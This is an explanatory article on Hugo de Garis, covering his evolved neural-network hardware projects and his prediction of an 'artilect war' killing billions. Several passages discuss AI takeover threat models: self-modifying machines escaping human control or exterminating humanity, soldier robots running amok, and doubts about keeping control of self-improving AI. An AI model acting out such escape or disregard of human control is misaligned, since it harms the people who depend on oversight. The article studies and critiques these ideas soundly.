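# Hugo de Garis: building artificial brains while predicting that they would lead to billions of deaths

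## Who was Hugo de Garis, and what did he predict?

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired Australian computer scientist who spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. His project, CAM-Brain, used a specially designed computer that evolved small networks of simulated brain cells and was meant to run thousands of them together. De Garis also predicted that machines descended from this kind of work would divide humanity and cause a war that would kill billions of people before the end of the twenty-first century. He discussed both the project and the prediction with journalists, at conferences and in his books, sometimes on the same page.

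Other technologists of the time also warned about technology while continuing their work. Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis*, from about 2001, compares him with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Goertzel, an AI researcher, pointed out that Joy and Lanier worked on things only loosely connected with the technologies they feared, whereas de Garis was building what he warned about. De Garis told him, "I feel I am part of the problem."

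### The terms

According to World Wide Words, a website on English usage, de Garis apparently coined the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". Some people came to use it loosely for any device that learns on its own, but *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an early version of the book he published in 2005, defined artilects as machines of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. An older paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), also requires that an artilect be able to modify its own structure, and it excludes any machine that stays obedient to human commands, however clever. Neither a talking household robot nor anything de Garis built is an artilect by either definition.

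A Cosmist is a person who wants humanity to build artilects and accepts the risk that they will wipe humanity out. The name comes from "cosmos", because Cosmists judge the matter on the scale of the universe, where they think losing one species matters little compared with creating gods. A Terran, from the Latin for "earth", is a person who opposes building artilects because of that risk.

De Garis later treated the Cyborgs, people who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, as a separate third group. In the 2001 text, they appear mainly in his response to people who had suggested that if humans merged with the machines, there would be nothing left to fight about. He thought this hope was naive and replied that people would not all convert at the same speed. He also claimed that a piece of matter the size of a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing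 capacity of a brain, so Terrans would see a person who had added one as an "artilect in human disguise". He expected Terrans to hate the Cyborgs as much as they hated the machines, and to trust their neighbours less because they could not tell who was a Cyborg.

De Garis used "gigadeath" to mean billions of deaths, the toll he expected from any major war late in this century. He reached that figure by extending the trend of rising death counts in major wars since Napoleon.

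### The predicted war

De Garis gives the fullest step-by-step account in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book. The 2001 text supplies much of the domestic detail. The story starts with people buying home robots to clean, teach, mind the children and keep them company. Every few years they trade them in for a smarter model, as buyers of personal computers did in the 1980s and 1990s. Some owners notice that the robots are getting closer to human intelligence, and begin to ask how far this will go and whether anyone should set a limit.

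By then, de Garis supposed, it would be very hard to stop the development of artificial brains. They would be the basis of the world's largest industry, and the defence ministries of the United States and China would each be afraid of falling behind in robot soldiers. Only a mass political movement could block the development. In his scenario, such a movement forms, and so do parties that oppose it. Their argument becomes hostile and then violent. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs and arsonists attack robot factories.

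In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans have to strike before artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, because unmodified humans would lose any fight against them. He imagined the Terrans seizing power in a coup against a world government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century, and starting a purge intended to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have anticipated this and armed themselves. They retaliate at once, both sides use late twenty-first-century weapons, and billions die.

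De Garis's Terrans think it justifiable to kill a few hundred or a few million Cosmists to save everyone else. The billions of deaths he predicts come from the war that follows. Goertzel's profile is not quite accurate in describing the Terrans as willing to kill billions.

In the war de Garis predicted, humans kill each other over whether to build artilects. The war could begin before any artilect exists, since the Terrans attack to prevent the first one. Extermination by artilects is a separate danger, and de Garis spoke of it with much less confidence. He observed that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, and that a vastly superior mind might regard people in the same way. It might equally treat its human creators with respect, or leave Earth and ignore them. He claimed only that nobody could be sure which would happen.

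He was surer about the war. *Artilects & stuff*, an internet post from September 1999, quotes him as calling a war with billions of dead "almost inevitable" before the century's end, and in 2001 he wrote that a major war was "almost certain". The 2008 paper is less consistent. Its abstract states that the war "will" kill billions, but the paper later describes the war as "likely", or as something to which the issue "may lead".

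De Garis thought that fear of extermination would cause the war. If he was right, someone who builds artificial brains adds to the danger of extermination only if the work eventually leads to an artilect, but adds to the danger of war as soon as the work makes artilects believable enough to fight over, even if that person's own machines come to nothing.

### The warning of 1989

De Garis described the conflict in print before he had a brain project. He wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* in May 1989, and the philosophy journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it in 1990. A companion article, *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), appeared in *AI Magazine* in June 1989. In it, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two.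 He also predicted that the question of which species should dominate the planet would become the main issue in world politics, and he called for a world conference on the subject.

The philosophy paper begins its moral argument with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. De Garis wrote that very few of them thought hard, immediately after the announcement that the uranium atom had split, about what life in a nuclear age would mean or about a war that might kill billions. Some AI researchers feared that their field was about to repeat the mistake by rushing to build more sophisticated machines. He thought the new case was worse in one respect. People control an atomic bomb, which is "totally stupid", but an artilect would experiment on its own design, and humans would not be intelligent enough to foresee the results. Even if its makers gave it a moral code favourable to humanity, the code might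 not survive the changes.

De Garis thought a worldwide ban would need a world state to enforce it, and he doubted that one would exist within the 20 to 50 years he was considering. Meanwhile, armed forces would argue that the other side was building smarter soldiers. He thought the artilect question was by itself a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government within a generation.

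De Garis then asked whether a ban or moratorium, if governments did agree on one, should last for ever. Could one not argue, he wrote, that humanity has "the moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution", and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale? He did not answer, but from the start, in the same paper as his warning, he raised the possibility that building artilects might be an obligation as well as a temptation.

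The Cosmists also appear in the paper, along with their opponents, whom he then called "Terras". He foresaw a bitter conflict between the two groups on "a planetary and military scale", but didn't estimate how many people would die in it. The paper's figure of billions refers to nuclear war. He suggested avoiding the conflict by shipping the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects "and suffer the consequences". He conceded that Terran politicians might refuse even this, because the artilects could come back.

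### The work and the warnings, side by side

De Garis was in his early forties and new to research when he wrote these papers. He had taken degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia and emigrated at 23. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then worked for years in the computer industry, which bored him. At 40 he went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. The networks he evolved there had at most 16 simulated neurons.

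He had more experience with publicity. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for "masculism", his name for a men's liberation movement, and by his own count he appeared more than 150 times in half a dozen countries. He wrote in 2001 that this had taught him he was "capable of pushing a new ideology to the media", and that it gave some insight into what he was doing with Cosmism.

Sources disagree slightly about the year of de Garis's doctorate, though the rest of the chronology is firmer. The Krasnow Institute at George Mason University gave 1991 in the notice for a seminar he gave in 1999, as did the interviewer Nikola Danaylov in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012). Other accounts give 1992.

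| Date | His work | His public statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Doctoral student in Brussels; begins evolving neural networks | Writes the philosophy paper in May; *AI Magazine* publishes his article in June |
| 1991 or 1992 | Completes the doctorate | |
| 1992 | Research fellow in Tsukuba, Japan; has the idea of evolving circuits directly in hardware | |
| 1993 | Joins the ATR laboratory in Kyoto and starts the brain project | Announces a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001 |
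| 1999 | ATR takes delivery of the first CAM-Brain Machine, still with faults | Calls a war with billions of dead "almost inevitable" |
| 2000–2001 | Continues at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which goes bankrupt in 2001 | Sets out the war in the 2001 version of *The Artilect War* |
| 2001–2006 | Teaches at Utah State University | Publishes *The Artilect War* as a book in 2005 |
| 2006–2010 | Professor in Wuhan and then Xiamen; starts a four-year artificial brain project for China in 2008 | Presents the 2008 conference paper |
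| 2010 | Retires | |
| 2012 | Studies advanced mathematics and physics, and posts free lectures online | Restates the prediction in Danaylov's interview |
| 2026 | Still retired from brain building | Repeats the warning in a long interview |

De Garis's public warnings date from two articles of 1989, about four years before the CAM-Brain project, though short biographies sometimes place their start in the CAM-Brain years. He described the danger in print while he was still a student and then looked for the means to build the brains, so he was not an engineer who discovered late in his career that his life's work was dangerous and found it too hard to give up. The sequence was not entirely neat, since he began evolving neural networks at about the time he wrote the articles, and his earliest warning did not include the later death toll. But he knew the main outline of the danger before he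 moved to Kyoto.

He continued to give the warning after he had a laboratory. In March 1999 the philosophy paper was available on his web page at ATR, under his title as head of the Brain Builder Group. Around the turn of 2000 he wrote an article for Times Higher Education that described the robot kitten his artificial brain was going to control, mentioned plans for a bigger machine, and ended with godlike brains that "one day may decide to exterminate us". In the 2008 paper he appealed to philosophers to take up the subject, said that the technical community was "creating the problem", and gave as his example the brain project he was then directing in China, which had a budget of three million yuan.

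De Garis stopped building artificial brains when he retired, but he kept making his prediction. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (10 June 2026) summarises a 90-minute interview with him, apparently conducted by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. According to the summary, de Garis still warned of an artilect war and was still torn between the grandeur of artilects and their danger. He also admired current AI systems and doubted that humanity could guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves.

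He had described that division most sharply in 2001, when he wrote that he would be proud on his deathbed to be considered the "father of the artificial brain", but that the prospect of history condemning him as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He expected to die in 30 or 40 years, before anyone could build an artilect, and thought his grandchildren would face the war.

Suppose a person sincerely believes, as de Garis said he did, that godlike machines are possible, that the effort to build them will very probably set off a war that kills billions, and that the machines might later kill the survivors. Suppose he also knows how to take some of the first steps towards building them, and a laboratory will pay for the work. He could refuse, campaign to have the work stopped, or do it quietly. De Garis did the work and told everyone what he thought it would lead to. He made that choice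 believing his forecast, so even if the forecast was bad, that would not by itself excuse him. What is someone with these beliefs and skills morally permitted to do?

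## What did the CAM-Brain project build, and how far did it get?

The CAM-Brain project built a working computer for evolving small neural networks, and four of these machines existed by early 2001, but it did not produce an artificial brain. Why it failed depends on how de Garis's method worked and which parts of it he got to work. Whether the failure makes him any less responsible is a separate question.

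### Evolving a network

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, that pass signals to one another. Each neuron multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal if the total passes a threshold. The network's behavior depends on its weights, so the builder has to find good ones.

De Garis searched for them with a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection. In his doctoral work, for example, as he described it in 2001, he connected each of 16 neurons to all 16, including itself, which made 256 connections. He wrote the weight of each connection as an 8-digit binary number, so a string of 256 x 8 = 2,048 zeros and ones described one complete network.

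The computer starts with, say, 100 random strings. It builds the network that each string describes, uses the network's outputs to set the angles of a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measures how far the legs walk in a fixed time. The program keeps the strings whose legs walk furthest and deletes the rest. It copies the remaining strings, flips an occasional digit at random, and sometimes cuts two strings at the same place and swaps the pieces. Most of these changes make the walking worse, but now and then one improves it, and the improved string leaves more copies. After several hundred rounds the legs walk quite well. The engineer only needs a way to score the walking and doesn't have to work out what the 256 weights should be.

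As far as de Garis knew, he was the first to evolve networks whose outputs changed over time. He then simulated a four-legged creature called Lizzy, with one network for walking straight, others for turning, pecking at food and mating, and more to detect signals and decide which behaviour to switch on. He came to think that a large enough collection of such networks would deserve the name "artificial brain". In a 1996 progress report, *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he recalled that virtually every network he tried to evolve at this stage had evolved successfully, which impressed him deeply. But every network he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and about a dozen was the practical limit.

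### From software to chips

In the summer of 1992 an engineer at George Mason University told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring the user sets by sending in a string of binary digits. Users can rewire some types as often as they like. De Garis saw that his genetic algorithm could evolve the string of digits. A computer could wire a chip at random, score what the circuit did, alter the string and wire the chip again, all at electronic speed. He called the idea evolvable hardware and promoted it at conferences. By 2001 NASA and the US Department of Defense were holding their third workshop on the subject.

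When de Garis moved to ATR in 1993, he started with cellular automata rather than chips. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each hold one of a limited number of states, usually pictured as colours. At every tick of a clock, each cell changes colour according to its own colour and those of its immediate neighbours. One rule might turn an orange cell brown if the cell above it is red, the one to the right yellow, the one below blue and the one to the left green. De Garis liked this medium because memory was cheap and each cell's state could be stored in one byte, so a workstation with a gigabyte of memory could hold a billion cells.

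His networks first grew in this grid. Signal cells travelled down the middle of trails three cells wide, and when they reached the end of a trail they made it extend, turn or split. The trails became axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, and dendrites, which carry signals towards one. Where an axon ran into a dendrite, the two formed a junction, or synapse. When growth stopped, the same trails began to carry neural signals and the computer scored the output. The genetic algorithm changed the weights only indirectly, by altering the sequence of growth instructions. A signal weakened steadily as it travelled along a dendrite, so the farther a synapse was from its neuron, the smaller its weight.

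De Garis had to write the rules for all this by hand. The two-dimensional version took about 11,000. Its networks evolved to output a constant signal, oscillate at a chosen frequency and measure the velocity of a moving line, though evolving the oscillator took a day on a workstation. Trails on a flat grid inevitably block one another, so he spent about two more years on a three-dimensional version. He later said it had roughly 60,000 rules, but according to the 1996 report, more than 140,000 had already been written and 150,000 were expected. Either way, there were far too many to build into a chip.

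Felix Gers, a young German student who joined de Garis for 1996, solved the problem. De Garis explained what he needed, and two weeks later Gers returned with a much simpler model called CoDi, for "collect and distribute". Its trails are one cell wide, and its signals are one-bit pulses instead of the old model's 8-bit signals. A cell can be blank, a neuron, part of an axon or part of a dendrite. Each cell also holds six digits of the genetic string, one for each face of the cube, which steer the trails growing through it. Dendrites collect pulses for a neuron, which raises or lowers a counter by one depending on the face where each pulse arrives. When the count passes a threshold, usually two, the neuron fires a pulse, which its axons distribute.

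### The machine and its capacity

Michael Korkin, a Russian-American engineer in Boulder, Colorado, turned Gers's model into hardware. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara described the CAM-Brain Machine most fully in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (2000), a report they wrote in December 1998, before the machine was finished. The machine has 72 reconfigurable chips from the American company Xilinx. Each chip holds a block of 4 x 6 x 8 = 192 cells, and together they make a cube of 24 x 24 x 24 = 13,824 cells. The cube has room for one neuron in every 12 cells, or at most 1,152 neurons. Each cube is one module, and the chips can hold only one module at a time.

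In its first mode of operation, the machine evolves modules. A long run tests up to 60,000 candidate networks for up to 1,000 clock ticks each, or about 829 billion cell updates. The CAM-Brain Machine performs 130 billion updates a second, so a long run takes between six and seven seconds, and a shorter one takes about a second. The group's previous machine, the CAM-8 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, performed 200 million updates a second and would have needed 69 minutes for the long run.

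In the second mode, the machine runs a whole brain one module at a time. It loads a finished module from memory into the chips, runs it briefly, stores its outputs as inputs for other modules, and loads the next. *CoDi Technique*, another ATR report (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999), gives the exact limits as 64,640 modules and 74,465,280 neurons. De Garis usually rounded these to 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons. At 13,824 cells each, 64,000 modules contain about 885 million cells, so 130 billion updates a second are enough to update every cell about 147 times a second.

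The group described this as fast enough to control a robot in real time. But the group wrote in its December 1998 report that a robot would need 50 to 100 updates of each module, 10 to 20 times a second, or 500 to 2,000 updates a second. A full brain would have fallen well short of that. A brain of 10,000 modules, the report's example, would have reached about 940 updates a second.

These figures describe the machine's capacity. It had room for 75 million neurons, but somebody still had to evolve the modules that would fill it.

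### What single modules could do

While Korkin was building the machine, the group tested CoDi modules in software. An engineer chose the inputs and the desired output, and the genetic algorithm searched for a network that produced that output from those inputs.

| Task for one module | Best result |
|---|---|
| Fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 output digits correct after about 20 generations |
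| Stay silent for 30 ticks, fire for 20, stay silent for 20 | Perfect after about 150 generations, and later after about 50 |
| The same kind of timer with five blocks | 95.7% of the maximum score |
| Tell apart a faster and a slower square wave | 48 more pulses for one than for the other in 90 ticks |
| Detect a moving line | 35 more pulses for the line than for random dots |
| Delay its output longer when incoming pulses are less frequent | 97.4% of the maximum score, on the training examples |
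| Switch on after four pulses at one input and off after four at another | Correct on all 32 test examples |

The first five results come from de Garis and colleagues and the last two from Buller and colleagues. A perfect score on the first task was impossible because signals take a few ticks to cross the module.

The pulses were awkward for engineers to think about, so the group also devised a way to read them as a smooth curve. Each pulse adds the same short curve to the output, starting at the tick when the pulse occurs, and overlapping curves add up. If the short curve has the values 1, 4, 9, 5 and -2, pulses on two consecutive ticks give an output that begins 1, 5 (4 + 1), 13 (9 + 4). The machine could compare this output with a target curve and score the difference.

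The group was proudest of the line detector, which it compared to the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize for discovering in the visual system of cats. The test was easier than the comparison suggests. A module had to distinguish a line moving down a grid from dots in random positions, and could do so without being able to tell down from up. The switch is better evidence because the algorithm had not used the 32 test examples during evolution. The module also responded properly to three pulses, although the task did not require this.

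Nobody knew how the line detector worked. The report acknowledges this as a trade-off that gave better engineering but worse science. De Garis had made a principle of it in 1996, arguing that a genetic algorithm can produce systems too complex for any engineer to design because it needs only a score. His choice of a method whose products their own makers could not explain has some moral weight, because he had warned in 1989 that humans would be unable to foresee what a self-modifying artilect would become.

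De Garis used "evolvability" to mean how readily a given type of network evolves to do what the engineer wants, and the project struggled with it. He admitted in 2001 that modules often evolved badly and sometimes did not evolve at all, and that there was no theory to help. The December 1998 report identified the single-pulse signals as a suspected cause. His doctoral networks had used signals of 8 to 10 binary digits and had evolved remarkably well, which helped persuade him that brain building would work. Simplifying the signals let the networks fit on a chip but, if the suspicion was right, also made them less evolvable.

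Each module could also do only a limited amount. *Using Evolvable Hardware Techniques to Build a 75 Million Neuron Artificial Brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001), a plain-language article, showed a module that followed a varying target curve fairly well for a while and then diverged from it. A longer movement would need several modules, each producing one segment of it.

The first results from the hardware appeared in two 2001 conference papers, *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues). In both, De Garis and his colleagues write that single modules must evolve well enough before anyone can build a brain from them. Eight years after the project began, the team was still working on whether modules could evolve that well.

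### The architecture and the kitten

De Garis planned to use evolution only to produce the individual modules. Human "brain architects" would decide what each of the tens of thousands of modules should do and connect them by hand. He had turned to evolution because he thought a brain was probably too complex for people to design, but his plan left the overall design to people. The December 1998 report called this design work the project's greatest research challenge.

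The report also estimated that four engineers could specify a 32,000-module brain in two years, if an engineer needed half an hour to think up each module's task, test and connections. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that every module evolves without trouble and that somebody knows which 32,000 tasks a brain should consist of. The systems that the report suggested trying first, such as a device for recognising capital letters, had about a dozen modules.

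The brain was to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, from the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. The group designed a body about 25 centimetres long with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and a radio link to the machine. They picked a kitten partly because it would attract the media, and they hoped the publicity would bring money after 2001. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a 1999 talk, de Garis called the robot "purely a means to show off" what the brain could do. He told Bashor (1999), a reporter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that the test of success was whether the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour (*Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*).

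The group also compromised on the kitten's movements. Testing thousands of candidate networks on a physical robot would have been too slow, so the group planned to evolve the movements in commercial simulation software, at software speed. Bashor reported in January 1999 that the kitten should be running about within a couple of years. A February 2001 copy of de Garis and Korkin's article still put this about two years away, but the kitten never got its brain.

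### The promise of a billion neurons

In 1993, de Garis promised to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He repeated the promise in the title of a book chapter, *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001* (de Garis, 1995). Most researchers at the time were working with tens or hundreds of neurons, and some of them laughed at him.

De Garis set out the calculation behind the number in the 1996 progress report. Growing and testing one network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes on his workstation, so a run with 10 candidates and 100 generations took 4.6 days. The CAM-8 could do it in under a minute. He assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years, which over eight years gives a 16-fold gain in each, or 256-fold together. Ten machines of 2001 could therefore evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion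 in 19 months, or a billion in two months with a hundred machines.

This was reasonable as a forecast of computing speed, and the CAM-Brain Machine beat it, with 130 billion updates a second against the 51 billion he had assumed. But he noted that his estimates left out human thinking time, which turned out to be the larger part of the job. He also asked in passing what one would want to do with a billion evolved neurons, but the project never got far enough for anyone to have to answer.

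The schedule slipped for more ordinary reasons too. In January 1997, the mailing-list post *FYI:COMP:de Garis* (Leitl, 1997) passed on notes from de Garis's website, according to which the machine was expected by that summer. That December, another mailing-list post, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, quoted his claim that the group already had 10 million neurons and would reach the billion on time. A year later the group was planning for at most 40 million, though it wrote in its report that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". Meanwhile, Xilinx had stopped making the chip. Korkin had to fight the company for its remaining stock. The chips arrived untested, and he had to test them himself with a very small staff. ATR received the first machine in early 1999, with faults. De Garis and Korkin wrote that research on it began in December 1999, but de Garis wrote elsewhere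 that proper evolution experiments had to wait until the middle of 2000.

In 2001 de Garis defended the outcome by writing that the machine could handle 75 million neurons, only one order of magnitude short of a billion. But he had promised a brain, and 75 million was the capacity of a memory he had not begun to fill. In the same text, he conceded that he had no artificial brain to show anyone and that some journalists were getting impatient.

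The machine cost about $500,000 and evolved networks of up to 1,152 neurons in seconds. *Guinness World Records* listed it. A Belgian speech-processing laboratory bought one, as did Starlab in Brussels, which de Garis joined in February 2000. The Brussels government gave him a million dollars to build a brain that would control a small robot.

### Brussels and China

The only detailed account of how the project ended in Brussels is de Garis's own, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reposted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002). According to de Garis, the machine arrived in the summer of 2000, and switching it on often cut the power in Starlab's old building. It worked well after a move to larger premises, but Starlab's chief executive had not paid the full price, and de Garis's hardware colleague turned it off over the internet.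 De Garis left for his summer conferences in 2001 expecting a loan to settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt, and he had seen the machine running for only about a month.

He wrote this while bitter towards both men, and he had $100,000 of his own money in the company, so it gives only his side of the quarrel. In early 2001, while the laboratory was still open, de Garis himself expected the architecture to take several more years, and the team had not finished testing single modules, so the bankruptcy does not explain why the brain was missing.

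At Utah State University, de Garis turned for a time to quantum computing, and announced in 2002 that it would make evolutionary methods largely redundant. He returned to evolved modules in China, where he won a four-year grant of 3 million yuan, starting in 2008, to build a brain of about 15,000 modules.

Accounts differ on where the China-Brain Project took place. The entry *Hugo de Garis* on a transhumanism wiki puts it at Wuhan University, with the 3 million yuan. *The China-Brain Project*, the project's own six-month report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, puts it at Xiamen University, with 10.5 million yuan, about 20 people and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules. De Garis worked in Wuhan before moving to Xiamen, so he very probably won the original grant at Wuhan and took the project with him, and it then grew with support from Fujian province. The group did its reported work in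 Xiamen.

By October 2008 the group had written a new type of network that could take in a colour photograph of 60 x 60 pixels (10,800 input values). The group photographed six people from five angles each. It evolved a detector for one person's face using three pictures of that person and three of each of two others, and the detector then recognised the remaining pictures of that person. A detector for shoes rejected faces about 95% of the time. Unlike most of the CoDi modules, these did something a visitor could understand, but six faces make a very small test.

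The group gave up on evolving movement. It bought a commercial robot, the waist-high Nao, and controlled its motors with the manufacturer's software. The program for connecting modules did not yet exist, and the first "micro-brain", of a dozen or so modules, was still a plan. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010), a later description of the project, again presents a scheme for evolving tens of thousands of modules and connecting them. De Garis retired that year, before the project was due to end in 2011. The only thing the project is known to have delivered is a set of detectors for single objects.

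De Garis also argued in the six-month report that China should aim to dominate a future artificial brain industry. The report described plans to persuade two government ministers to adopt a 20-year strategy, which would include a NASA-like agency with thousands of engineers and scientists. He was encouraging China to speed up even though, in the war scenario he presented the same year, its rivalry with the United States was one of the forces that made artificial brains so hard to stop.

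### Technical legacy

Very little of CAM-Brain's method survives in the AI systems that later succeeded. Developers train today's large language models by gradient descent instead of a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm gets one score for a whole network, with no information about which of its thousands of digits to change, so it makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Gradient descent uses a calculation called backpropagation to work out whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error. The program then adjusts all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the error, which is an enormous advantage in a network with billions of weights. CoDi could not use backpropagation in its usual form, because the calculation needs outputs that change smoothly with the weights, and a CoDi network sends on-off pulses through wiring that has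 either grown or not.

Buller and colleagues at ATR conceded in 1999 that networks trained by the rival method, backpropagation, could already read handwriting, drive cars and make medical diagnoses, while CoDi modules could do little more than turn a frequency into a delay or act as a switch. But they pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also compared badly with a train. They expected CoDi to overtake backpropagation eventually because researchers could keep adding modules almost without limit, and because whole robots built from modules could themselves evolve. The Wrights' aeroplane had at least flown a few hundred feet, however, whereas nobody had yet connected CoDi modules into anything that controlled a robot.

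De Garis was right that neural networks had to become vastly bigger than those of the early 1990s and that they would need special hardware. By 2010 his group was evolving its modules on a Tesla, a small supercomputer built around Nvidia graphics processors. Within a few years, other researchers were using Nvidia's graphics processors to train much larger networks by gradient descent.

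## Did he have good grounds for predicting billions of deaths?

De Garis had reasonable grounds for expecting very intelligent machines, and for expecting people to quarrel over them. He had poor grounds for expecting the quarrel to kill billions. He never set the forecast out as a formal argument, but it has five steps:

1. Artilects become possible this century.
2. People divide almost evenly over whether to build them.
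3. Each side comes to see the other as a mortal threat.
4. The Terrans have to strike before artilects exist.
5. The war that follows kills billions.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 59% chance. At 80% a step, the total falls to 33%. To be 95% sure of the war and its death toll, someone would have to be about 99% sure of every step. De Garis believed that many routes led to the same war, which would raise the total, but the routes he described share most of these steps.

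### The hardware argument

De Garis based his case for artilects on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. In the 2008 paper, he extended the trend to about 2020, when he expected a single atom to store one bit. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly 10^24 atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object performs about 10^39 bit flips a second. De Garis gave the figure as 10^40, but a factor of ten hardly affects his argument.

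He estimated the brain's speed by taking 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and assuming that every connection carries at most 10 bits a second. That makes 10^16 bits a second, so the hand-held object would be a trillion trillion (10^24) times faster. He estimated that an asteroid-sized artilect could perform 10^52 bit flips a second. He knew that ordinary circuits packed so densely would destroy themselves with heat, so he relied on reversible computing, which in principle gives off almost none.

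The hardware of 2020 fell far short of this. Researchers at IBM had stored one bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they needed a laboratory microscope and extreme cold. A top-end phone in 2020 with 512 gigabytes of storage held about 4 x 10^12 bits, and de Garis's figure was more than 200 billion times that.

His economic forecasts were just as careless. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) predicted that the world would spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computing within 10 to 20 years. The world economy produced just under 100 trillion dollars in 2021. In the glossary of his 2001 book text, he estimated that the same market would be worth more than a trillion dollars by 2020, at least a hundred times less.

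But the possibility of artilects doesn't depend on these numbers. De Garis conceded that speed and memory are not intelligence, and observed in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10^16 without being intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing, once molecule-sized robots could explore a living brain. He also had a simpler and better argument. Nature assembles molecules into an intelligent brain every time a baby develops, so building one is possible, and science should learn how sooner or later. This argument doesn't show when that will happen, or that anything could be trillions of times more intelligent than a person, but it doesn't require single-atom memory.

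By 2026 developers had built AI systems that could hold a conversation, write working software and solve hard problems in mathematics, and they had done so without single-atom memory or a theory of the brain. These systems are not artilects, but de Garis's expectation of very intelligent machines has held up much better than the reasons he gave for it.

### The audience votes

De Garis at first expected about 90% of people to oppose building artilects. When he asked his lecture audiences to vote, they split 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, and he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. According to the 2008 paper, they had to answer yes or no when he asked whether they personally felt that humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe humanity out.

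These votes are very weak evidence. The voters had chosen to come to a talk about artilects and had just heard an enthusiast describe them. De Garis did not report how many audiences voted or how big they were. He gave them no way to answer "don't know", although he noticed that most people were, like him, highly ambivalent. And raising a hand in a lecture theatre doesn't commit anyone to act on their vote, let alone to fight.

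Opinion is much more lopsided in polls of the whole adult population. In the United States, people who are more worried than excited about AI far outnumber those who are more excited.

A person can worry about AI and still want artilects. Americans are also not typical of the world, since people in much of Asia are more enthusiastic about AI than people in North America and Europe. So the polls neither rule out nor support an even division worldwide.

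De Garis did not consistently believe in the even split. Later in the 2001 text, he gave his "gut feeling" that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear is so powerful. He thought it most probable that every country would eventually adopt Terran policies. He then rejected eight peaceful outcomes, assuming roughly equal numbers to dismiss one and a vast Terran majority to dismiss another.

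If nearly everyone is a Terran, governments would more likely suppress a small illegal movement, which would ordinarily kill far fewer people than a war between two halves of humanity. A small group with terrible weapons could still start a war, though.

### From disagreement to war

In de Garis's account, the Terrans have good reason to feel threatened, because the Cosmists want to gamble with everybody's life at odds nobody can calculate. He thought that only evolution could produce an artilect and that the result would be too complex to predict. The Cosmists stand to lose something they value as a religion, but their lives are in danger only if the Terrans give up on the law and decide to kill them.

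In the 2001 scenario, the law works for quite a long time. The public turns against intelligent machines after some incident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots getting out of control. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. A country such as Japan may refuse at first because its living standards depend on the industry, and other countries may respond with an embargo. Eventually the holdouts join the ban too, and the police hunt for Cosmists working in their basements.

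De Garis then said that as a Cosmist leader he would form a secret society and move several hundred people to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order that mined for a living. There they would build artilects and develop a weapon, such as an artificial plague that destroys human brains. When the Terrans found out and threatened to vaporise the colony, the colonists would reveal the weapon. De Garis compared the resulting stand-off to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union.

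He then writes, "Imagine now that a war does break out." He gives no reason why the stand-off should end in war, apart from the hatred between the two sides and the size of the stakes. Yet the conflict he most often compared with this one, between capitalism and communism, ended without a nuclear war. He did warn readers that this part of the story was speculation and called it a sample of what might happen, but he was more confident of the outcome than of any particular way of reaching it.

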